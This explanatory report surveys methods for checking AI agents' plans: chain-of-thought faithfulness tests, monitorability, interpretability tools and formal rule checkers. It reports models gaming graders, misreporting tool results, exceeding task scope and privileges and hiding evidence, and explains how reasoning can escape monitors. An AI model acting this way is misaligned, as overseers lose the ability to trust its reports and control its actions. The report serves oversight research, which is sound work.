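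The experiment only resembles agent work, because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and the models gave opinions instead of taking actions. Still, the difference appeared in every model from eight families, and an agent that reads a mailbox gets nearly all its clues in the form that these models disclosed least.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

The hint test can show that a model's stated reasoning left something out, but not whether the reasoning the model did state affected its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changed.

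Their simplest test cuts the reasoning short. For example, a chain of thought might have four sentences and lead to answer D. The experimenter removes all four and makes the model answer at once, then restores the sentences one at a time, asking again after each. If the answers are B, B, D, D and D, the model reached its conclusion by the second sentence, and the last two did not change it.

Another test is to insert a mistake into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. The experimenters changed 24 to 20 partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2. The model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning in that case.

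Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with a model of 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so those answers rarely depended on the written reasoning. Models have less need of written reasoning when they can already do a task without it. For seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters relied on its written reasoning more than the large one did. In a separate experiment with sums, models relied on it less when the sums were easier.

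They also checked whether the text might be a cover for some other process. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over having no reasoning, so the model wasn't simply using the extra time to compute something unstated. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so it probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. These are results for a 2023 model, but the tests remain in use. Davies and Bearman match tests to three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead:

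| What goes wrong | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a hint | The hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it |
| The model needs the extra computation, but the words don't describe it | Cut or alter the reasoning | The answer doesn't suffer as it should |
| The model encodes information in its phrasing | Reword the reasoning | Performance drops |

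No single test covers all three, and Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set.

Even if a model passed every test, its stated reasons might be incomplete. If Yue's agent changes its list when someone deletes the line about unopened mail, that line affected the list, but the word "unsubscribe" may have affected it too. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. Doing so would require measurements inside the network.

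These tests also give one result for a whole response, although a chain of thought can be faithful in some parts and not in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) makes this objection and cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

### Why the chain of thought is still worth reading

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. If it contains "the user said not to, but I'll do it anyway", a reviewer can stop the agent without knowing what else went into the decision. Researchers use the term *monitorability* for how well a monitor (a person or another model) can infer what a model is doing from its chain of thought.

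*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. The first checks whether a monitor can tell if a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the model's answer. The second checks whether it can identify the steps the model took to solve a problem. The third checks whether it can tell if the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

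A monitor can ignore an agent's words and judge its actions instead, as Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code does, but actions can be ambiguous. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly on an important test. Only the model's reasoning might show whether it was trying.

An agent's raw chain of thought can help show whether it misunderstood its authority. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission to go further, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages in reply. This could pass for a misunderstanding in the conversation alone, but in some of these cases Astra had identified the messages as automated in its raw chain of thought. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to provoke violations, Astra considered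 the scope of its task every time and still often went outside it, so an agent can discuss its limits in a plan and then ignore them.

One of the two main arguments for expecting the chain of thought to stay informative is that hard tasks need it. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This fits Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra problems. If an agent must work out in writing how to get around a permission check, its plan should be in the text.

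The other argument is that models have little control over what they write while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a March 2026 study of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task included an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters. The leading models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time, and they often detected that they were failing but still didn't comply. The research paper on the study, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 5 percent of the time when told to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". A model with this little control over its wording would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

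### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The argument that models have poor control over their chains of thought held for about six months. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about the style or content of its reasoning in 60.9 percent of its medium-length chains of thought (750 to 1,250 tokens), compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra could write a physics calculation in alternating capitals and small letters and still get it right. When told to think about anything except the history question it had been asked, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, and then named the correct official.

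The history question also bears on the argument from necessity, because Astra evidently didn't need to write out any reasoning to answer it. OpenAI found that the set of tasks Astra can do with no written reasoning is "greatly expanded", though it saw no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The argument from necessity therefore still holds for tasks that are hard for the model, but fewer tasks are hard for each new generation. Many of the tasks whose plans people want explained, like sorting a mailbox or booking a table, are probably too easy for the argument to apply.

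Astra's chain of thought also became less informative when nobody had asked it to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter or nearly empty reasoning, but in two test settings, longer reasoning didn't close the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these settings, on health questions, works like a hint test. A planted change shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. But Astra's *final answers* in that setting cited the planted information more often than its predecessor's did, the reverse of what Young found in open-weight models. Reviewers should read both the reasoning and the final answer when they can see both.

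Developers report different trends. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but no better at controlling its reasoning, and that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly better at controlling its reasoning.

Press reports attributed part of the change to Astra's design, a "looped" network that can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the design and is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the increase in control. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until people couldn't understand models' reasoning at all.

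### Training pressure on the reasoning

Developers can also make the chain of thought less reliable by trying to improve it. In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader lowers the score whenever the chain of thought mentions ignoring the user's limits. The model can raise its score by respecting the limits or by no longer mentioning them. Training may well teach it to stop mentioning them, which makes the reasoning look better without changing the behaviour. Rewarding chains of thought that cite the user's permission would carry a similar risk, because it would teach the model to cite permission whether or not it had any.

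OpenAI has a policy of not putting such pressure on the reasoning of its leading models, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had done so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the disclosure. In some training runs, the graders (themselves language models) could read the chains of thought. OpenAI discovered this by scanning its past runs with a system it had built to detect such cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the trajectories. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

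OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Graders with access to the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders without it, and the models' monitorability scores stayed about constant through the affected stages. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

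The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. The reviewer imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and that the grader marked it down only in those. That would be 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent, or 15 trajectories in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to omit those statements while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the overall score wouldn't change. The reviewer puts the chance of serious suppression of this kind at perhaps 3 percent. But reinforcement learning now runs on such a large scale that even a tiny fraction of it might be enough to cause this, and only the companies know the scale.

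Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Redwood Research points out that training pressure on a model's final outputs can also affect its chain of thought, and that new models can pick up unwanted behavior when developers train them on older models' outputs. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. The company is still looking for the cause.

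### Training a model to confess

If grading the chain of thought teaches a model to hide things, a developer could leave the chain of thought ungraded and train the model to write a separate report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this method. After finishing a task, the model writes a *confession* on request, which is graded only for honesty. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the work, a confession has to list the constraints that applied, how well the model met each one, and any ambiguities. OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5 Thinking, which had to confess in a quarter of its training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

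The method depends on keeping the two rewards separate. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests might cheat by deleting the tests that fail, and a careless grader would give it full marks. If the agent lost those marks by admitting this, training would teach it to keep quiet. Under OpenAI's scheme, which is meant to reveal violations rather than prevent them, the agent keeps the reward for the task and earns another for reporting the deletion. Four of the researchers, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in and collect a reward without losing what it gained. They expect the reward for reporting to be harder to cheat than the reward for the task.

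Another experiment suggests that training models to admit factual mistakes can also lead them to admit to hidden objectives. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes when answering questions and to admit them when asked. They then gave the models a harmful secret objective alongside an ordinary task and questioned them about the objective. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The trained models also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of the objective. However, the researchers had written these objectives into the models' instructions. It is less clear that a model could report an influence it had never put into words, such as an email sender whose tone swayed its decision.

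A model can only confess to a mistake it can recognise. A researcher who publishes as abhishuoza reproduced OpenAI's confession method on a small scale, with an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. An agent that misreads "find open reservations" as permission to book would list the instruction and sincerely but wrongly report that it had complied.

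A developer can request a confession after every run, or between the step that lists the messages and the step that deletes them, whereas the apology Yue received came only after someone had noticed the damage. But the agent would write the confession from the same context it uses for everything else. If compaction had already removed the instruction "don't action until I tell you to" from that context, the agent could list every constraint it still had and truthfully report that it had followed them all.

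## Reading a plan from the model's internal computation

A confession and a chain of thought are both text that the model wrote, so a reviewer who doubts one has little reason to trust the other. *Interpretability* researchers try to avoid this problem by studying the computation that produces the text. Whoever runs a language model can record every number it computes, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

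### Activations, probes and features

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to neural activity in the brain. If an agent has settled on a plan without writing it down, people can look for the plan in its activations.

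The simplest tool is a *probe*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent like Yue's was heading for a deletion before it issued the command. She could record activations from many runs, note which runs went on to delete something, and train a small program, the probe, to predict this from the activations. The probe usually multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts well on new runs, the activations contain information about the coming deletion.

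But the model may not use that information. A person's accent can reveal where she grew up without affecting what she orders for lunch. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a more open-ended method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, whose points are the active features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity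 of others and the score of the word the model produced.

One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Since the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features with California ones in the real model, which then answered "Sacramento".

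### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model had candidate rhymes before it began the line, rather than improvising most of it and finding a rhyme only at the end. The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, by promoting comparisons such as "like a".

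When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Similar changes elsewhere in the text had no effect. They also planted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word in 70 percent of cases. One poem opened with the moon's gentle light and originally continued with a "peaceful night". With "green" planted, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

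This is good evidence of a short plan, but the example was chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan. Across all the kinds of prompts they tried, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

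Later studies have been stricter about what counts as a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that the model internally represent a future word, and that this representation cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. A model that recites 0, 2, 4, 6 fails this test, even though a probe could easily predict its later numbers. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires a plan to affect the words leading up to the planned one.

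A model's plan can be as small as one word chosen in advance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it gets to "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested open-weight Qwen-3 models and found features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely. Switching such features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fixed many of the smaller models' mistakes. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned the line around it.

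*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe alone can be misleading, because it can find information at a position where the model doesn't use it. In the largest models tested from three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using information from the last word of the first line.

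By the same reasoning, detecting "delete" in an agent's activations with a probe doesn't establish that the agent has decided to delete anything. And in ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes were no better than word frequencies at predicting a word eight tokens ahead.

### How the model adds, and how it says it adds

An arithmetic example from Lindsey and colleagues shows the mismatch between a model's method and its explanation unusually clearly. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the result by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

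When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph contains no sign of it. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

A reviewer who checked the model's explanation would find nothing wrong with it, because carrying the 1 does give 95. The mismatch between the explanation and the model's computation is harmless here, but it wouldn't be if an agent misstated its rule for choosing which emails to delete.

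### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have recovered longer plans from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so planning ahead helps avoid pushes that make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner. They trained probes for concepts that a plan would need and watched the plan take shape inside the network. When they altered the plan, the network's moves changed. The planning process resembled a search that works from the start and the goal at once, and the network benefited from extra time to compute before acting.

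Most probes fail the causal test in this game too, although they predict well. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measures how often changing the activations along a probe's direction makes the network act accordingly. Only the probe for the directions in which boxes would move had a strong effect. The researchers could use it to hold the network to one of two equally good plans. When they forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually switched to a better one. So even an accurate reading of a plan may be out of date a few moves later.

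Sokoban also makes it much easier to find a plan inside the model than an inbox would. The researchers knew what a plan had to contain, because the only decisions are where to go and which box to push. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that sorts email, whose plan might include exceptions, guesses about what the user wants and a decision to wait for permission.

### Translating activations into sentences

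Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe activations in words, so researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for. An *activation oracle* takes another model's activations and a question about them, then writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

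The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. From activations alone, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model followed a hidden instruction while concealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method.

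Oracles are less helpful in practice than these results suggest. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that they make up details when asked for specifics. An oracle may also roughly reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced the vagueness with better training data, but their oracles still make things up frequently. One remedy is to ask ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. On the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left an answer for only 19.4 percent of the items.

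An oracle's question can also put an idea into its answer. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid this by working without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training minimises the average of

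‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstructed one. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

They repeated the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, and the description at the line break again mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" or came close. One attempt ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

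Some of the other cases look more like agent work. In one, Anthropic had told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its visible output did not discuss this, but in the descriptions of its activations, the line appeared as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

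In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 for a sum that comes to 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Checking for an intention requires a description taken before the act, because a later one may only show that the model recognises what it has done.

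### Who checks the translator?

A language model writes the descriptions of activations, and they are often wrong. In these experiments, they sometimes quote sentences that never appeared in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens.

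A description's reconstruction score doesn't establish which of its claims are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a waiter can find the right guest from the description "the man drinking the martini" even if the glass contains water. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises the question of what we can infer about each claim from a score for the whole description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging a single claim.

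Another approach is to train the verbaliser to be accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which a second language model judged the verbaliser's claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This substantially improved accuracy, though doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. But the judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. Its instructions were to neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, which are the claims a reviewer most wants to rely on.

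Some evidence suggests that the descriptions reveal more than a reader would get from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, native language or historical period. It almost always did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the author's text, so its activations seem to have held information that its direct answers didn't reflect. But a stronger model did much better from the text alone. Similarly, *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that a verbaliser can pass some older tests without any access to the other model's internals.

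The most discouraging result for reviewers comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which collected thousands of cases of odd behaviour by language models and used experiments to find the cause of each. In one case, a model made a coding mistake because two parameters had misleading names. The researchers could test this explanation by renaming the parameters and running the model 30 times to see whether the mistake went away.

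They then showed another AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a set of features, but none of those predicted better than an agent that had only read the transcript. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

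These behaviours were fairly simple, and the tools may do better on elaborate ones such as deceiving a grader. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive. That seems right, since a description can help an investigator decide where to look, but she then needs a different kind of evidence. Anthropic used descriptions this way when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, so Anthropic looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

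### Can a model report its own activations?

If a model could observe its own activations, it might be able to describe them without a separate verbaliser. Testing this is difficult, because a plausible answer about an inner state may just be imitation of how people talk about theirs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gets around the problem by planting the state:

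1. The researchers record the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations.
3. On some trials they add the pattern, and on control trials they add nothing.
4. They ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Without the control trials, a model that always answers yes would look perceptive. The follow-up study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials are controls.

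Models sometimes pass. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with capital letters before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Other models also did this, but less often. Reports that name the right concept can still contain inaccurate details. Opus 4.1 also called the thought "overly intense", which the researchers suspect is an embellishment that the question's wording encouraged.

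The experiment shows that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but not that the model can report why it chose an action, which is what Claude 3.5 Haiku got wrong about addition. An injected concept is also a single strong signal that the experimenters have told the model to look for, while an agent's reasons for picking certain emails may consist of many weak signals.

Training may help models report the reasons for their behaviour more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. Both became substantially better at predicting whether they would give the same answer without a planted hint, although their training had included no hints. Such predictions are easier to check than descriptions of an inner state, because anyone who can run the model can test them.

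### Long plans, permissions and limits

None of these experiments has recovered a plan as long as an agent needs. The rhymes that Ma and Rui studied came about eight tokens after the line break, while clearing a mailbox may take hundreds of commands. The full plan may not exist in the activations when the agent asks for approval, because the model chooses each command only when it reaches that step. Compaction would also change the text the model computes its activations from. Even a perfect reading at the time of approval could therefore miss problems that arise later.

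Anthropic's audits have come closer to finding a belief about authority. In one, the tools suggested that a model saw bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. In another, according to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges and removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A reviewer would want to treat an honest misunderstanding very differently from concealment. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a model's belief that an action was allowed is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed the action was forbidden, and the activations don't establish that.

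Researchers could test such readings the way Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. They could not observe the model's belief directly, so they changed things that should affect it, such as by making test prompts more realistic, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. The descriptions did change as expected, although not every difference was larger than chance would explain. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed signs of suspicion in the activations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any. To test readings about authority, researchers could give an agent the same task with clear permission, doubtful permission and no permission, and check whether the descriptions differ accordingly.

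A limit that the agent intends to keep is harder to detect in its internal computation than one it is breaking. In the macro case, the model had already broken the rule and had something to conceal. An agent that is following "don't action until I tell you to" and an agent that has lost the instruction but hasn't yet deleted anything may both be listing messages. To tell them apart, a tool would have to detect the instruction's influence during a step that doesn't test it. A more direct method is to run a copy of the agent in a copy of the mailbox and see whether it waits for approval.

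Describing activations also takes a lot of computation. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The mailbox that Wang and colleagues used was more than fifteen times that long. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging activations over a stretch of text before describing them. Averaging helped to reveal that a model was inventing a result, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage. However, it made the secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at one point. Averaging could also obscure a decision to ignore a limit if that decision shows up just as briefly.

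Someone in Yue's position can't use these tools on a commercial model because its activations stay on the company's computers. She could use them on an open-weight model if she had the hardware and expertise. Otherwise, she has to rely on the developer to examine the model before release, and that audit can't include her inbox or the instruction she is about to give.

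## Checking a plan against written rules by machine

Software can check an agent's proposed actions against a *policy*, a set of rules precise enough for a program to apply, even if nobody can read the agent's intentions from its activations. This check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, because a rule against deleting mail applies whatever the agent's reasons are. If the rule is stored outside the model's context, compaction can't remove it. If Yue's setup had blocked every trash command until she typed a set phrase, the agent could have lost her instruction without harming her inbox.

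The checker needs the plan in a form it can read, a description of what each action does, and the rules. Each of these can be wrong or incomplete.

### Simulating the steps

*Plan validation* simulates a plan without executing it. The validator starts from the current facts, checks the first action against the rules, updates the facts with that action's effects, and moves on to the next action. In the inbox with two copies of a contract, the agent may delete a message only if another copy remains. Deleting copy A passes, so the validator removes it from the simulated inbox. Deleting copy B then fails because no other copy is left there.

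Agents' plans usually branch because each step depends on what the last one returned, so a validator has to cover every branch. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for plans that an agent writes as short programs. The system converts the program into a map of all the points it can reach. A *model checker*, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, then tests each rule along every path.

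Some rules forbid an action under certain conditions, such as cutting a computer off from the network without approval. Others require something to happen eventually, such as closing every incident ticket that the agent opens. Software that checks one action at a time has trouble with the second kind, because no single action breaks the rule.

If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and CaMeLoT describes it to the agent in ordinary language so that the agent can repair the plan. In one example, a user asks an agent to analyse a security alert and isolate the affected computer if it is important. The plan lacks a required approval for the isolation. CaMeLoT can detect this before the agent uses any tool, whereas a check at the moment of isolation would detect it only after a long and expensive analysis. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any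 number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### The flight that nobody checked

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a check of this kind with a monitor that keeps working while the agent acts. In their main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. Before cancelling, the agent must verify that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old. The agent proposes this plan:

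1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan sounds reasonable, but it skips the check for flown flights. Soteria has that rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c, c′ concerns the same reservation as c, and c′ returned "true".

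In words, every cancellation c needs an earlier check c′ which confirmed that no flight on that reservation had been flown. The verifier follows each path through the plan and logs the calls the agent would make. The log for the path that cancels contains no such check, so the formula is false. Soteria rejects the plan, reports the failed rule to the planner, and lets it try again up to eight times.

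The monitor tests every tool call against the log of what the agent has done, because the language model may not follow a verified plan and sometimes no plan passes in time. If the agent tries to cancel without the check, the monitor blocks the call and names the check it has to make first. The agent makes the check, gets "true" and tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation. The plan also helps the agent recover from a block by showing which steps remain.

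He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. It committed no violations, while none of the four alternatives they compared it with was free of violations in more than 93 percent of tasks on any benchmark. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, show how this affected completed tasks:

| Tasks | Completed without a guard | Completed without a guard and without a violation | Completed with Soteria, all without a violation |
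|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

In customer service, the agent completed far more tasks with Soteria, partly because agents without it often gathered everything they needed and then passed the customer to a human. In the third row, the agent with Soteria completed more tasks within the rules but fewer tasks overall. Some of those rules require precautions that not every user would want, such as reading each file back after writing it.

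He and colleagues counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so finding zero violations shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the airline's policy. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers checked them against the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They still found wrong and missing formulas when they audited the results.

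Checking the plan in advance also prevented fewer violations than the monitor did. On the airline tasks, it reduced violations from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Only the full system, with the monitor, brought both to zero. Soteria also replans after each customer message, which roughly quadrupled the cost of an airline task for GPT-5.4-mini, from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

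### Turning a request into formulas

An airline can write its rules once and reuse them for every customer, but each user's request is new. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the request into formal conditions. A solver, which is a program that works out by logic alone whether conditions hold, then decides whether the agent met them. FormalJudge checks the record of a run after the agent has acted, but checking a plan would require the same translation.

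Their example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $800. The user adds that if she flies, the hotel has to start on the day she arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on March 16 and a hotel for $300 from March 15. FormalJudge breaks this down into small facts, such as the total cost and the two dates, and checks two conditions:

- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival: March 15 ≥ March 16, which is false

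The second condition fails, so the verdict is "unsafe". The language model only answers narrow questions about the record, and the solver combines the answers. Zhou and colleagues argue that language models are fairly good at finding single facts but bad at keeping track of several conditions that depend on one another.

However, the second condition doesn't quite match the user's request. She wanted the hotel booking to start on the day she arrived, but the formula also accepts any later day. A booking from March 20 would pass and leave her without a hotel for four nights, even though the solver evaluates the formula correctly. Since this error appeared in the published example of the method, a reviewer should expect some like it in everyday use.

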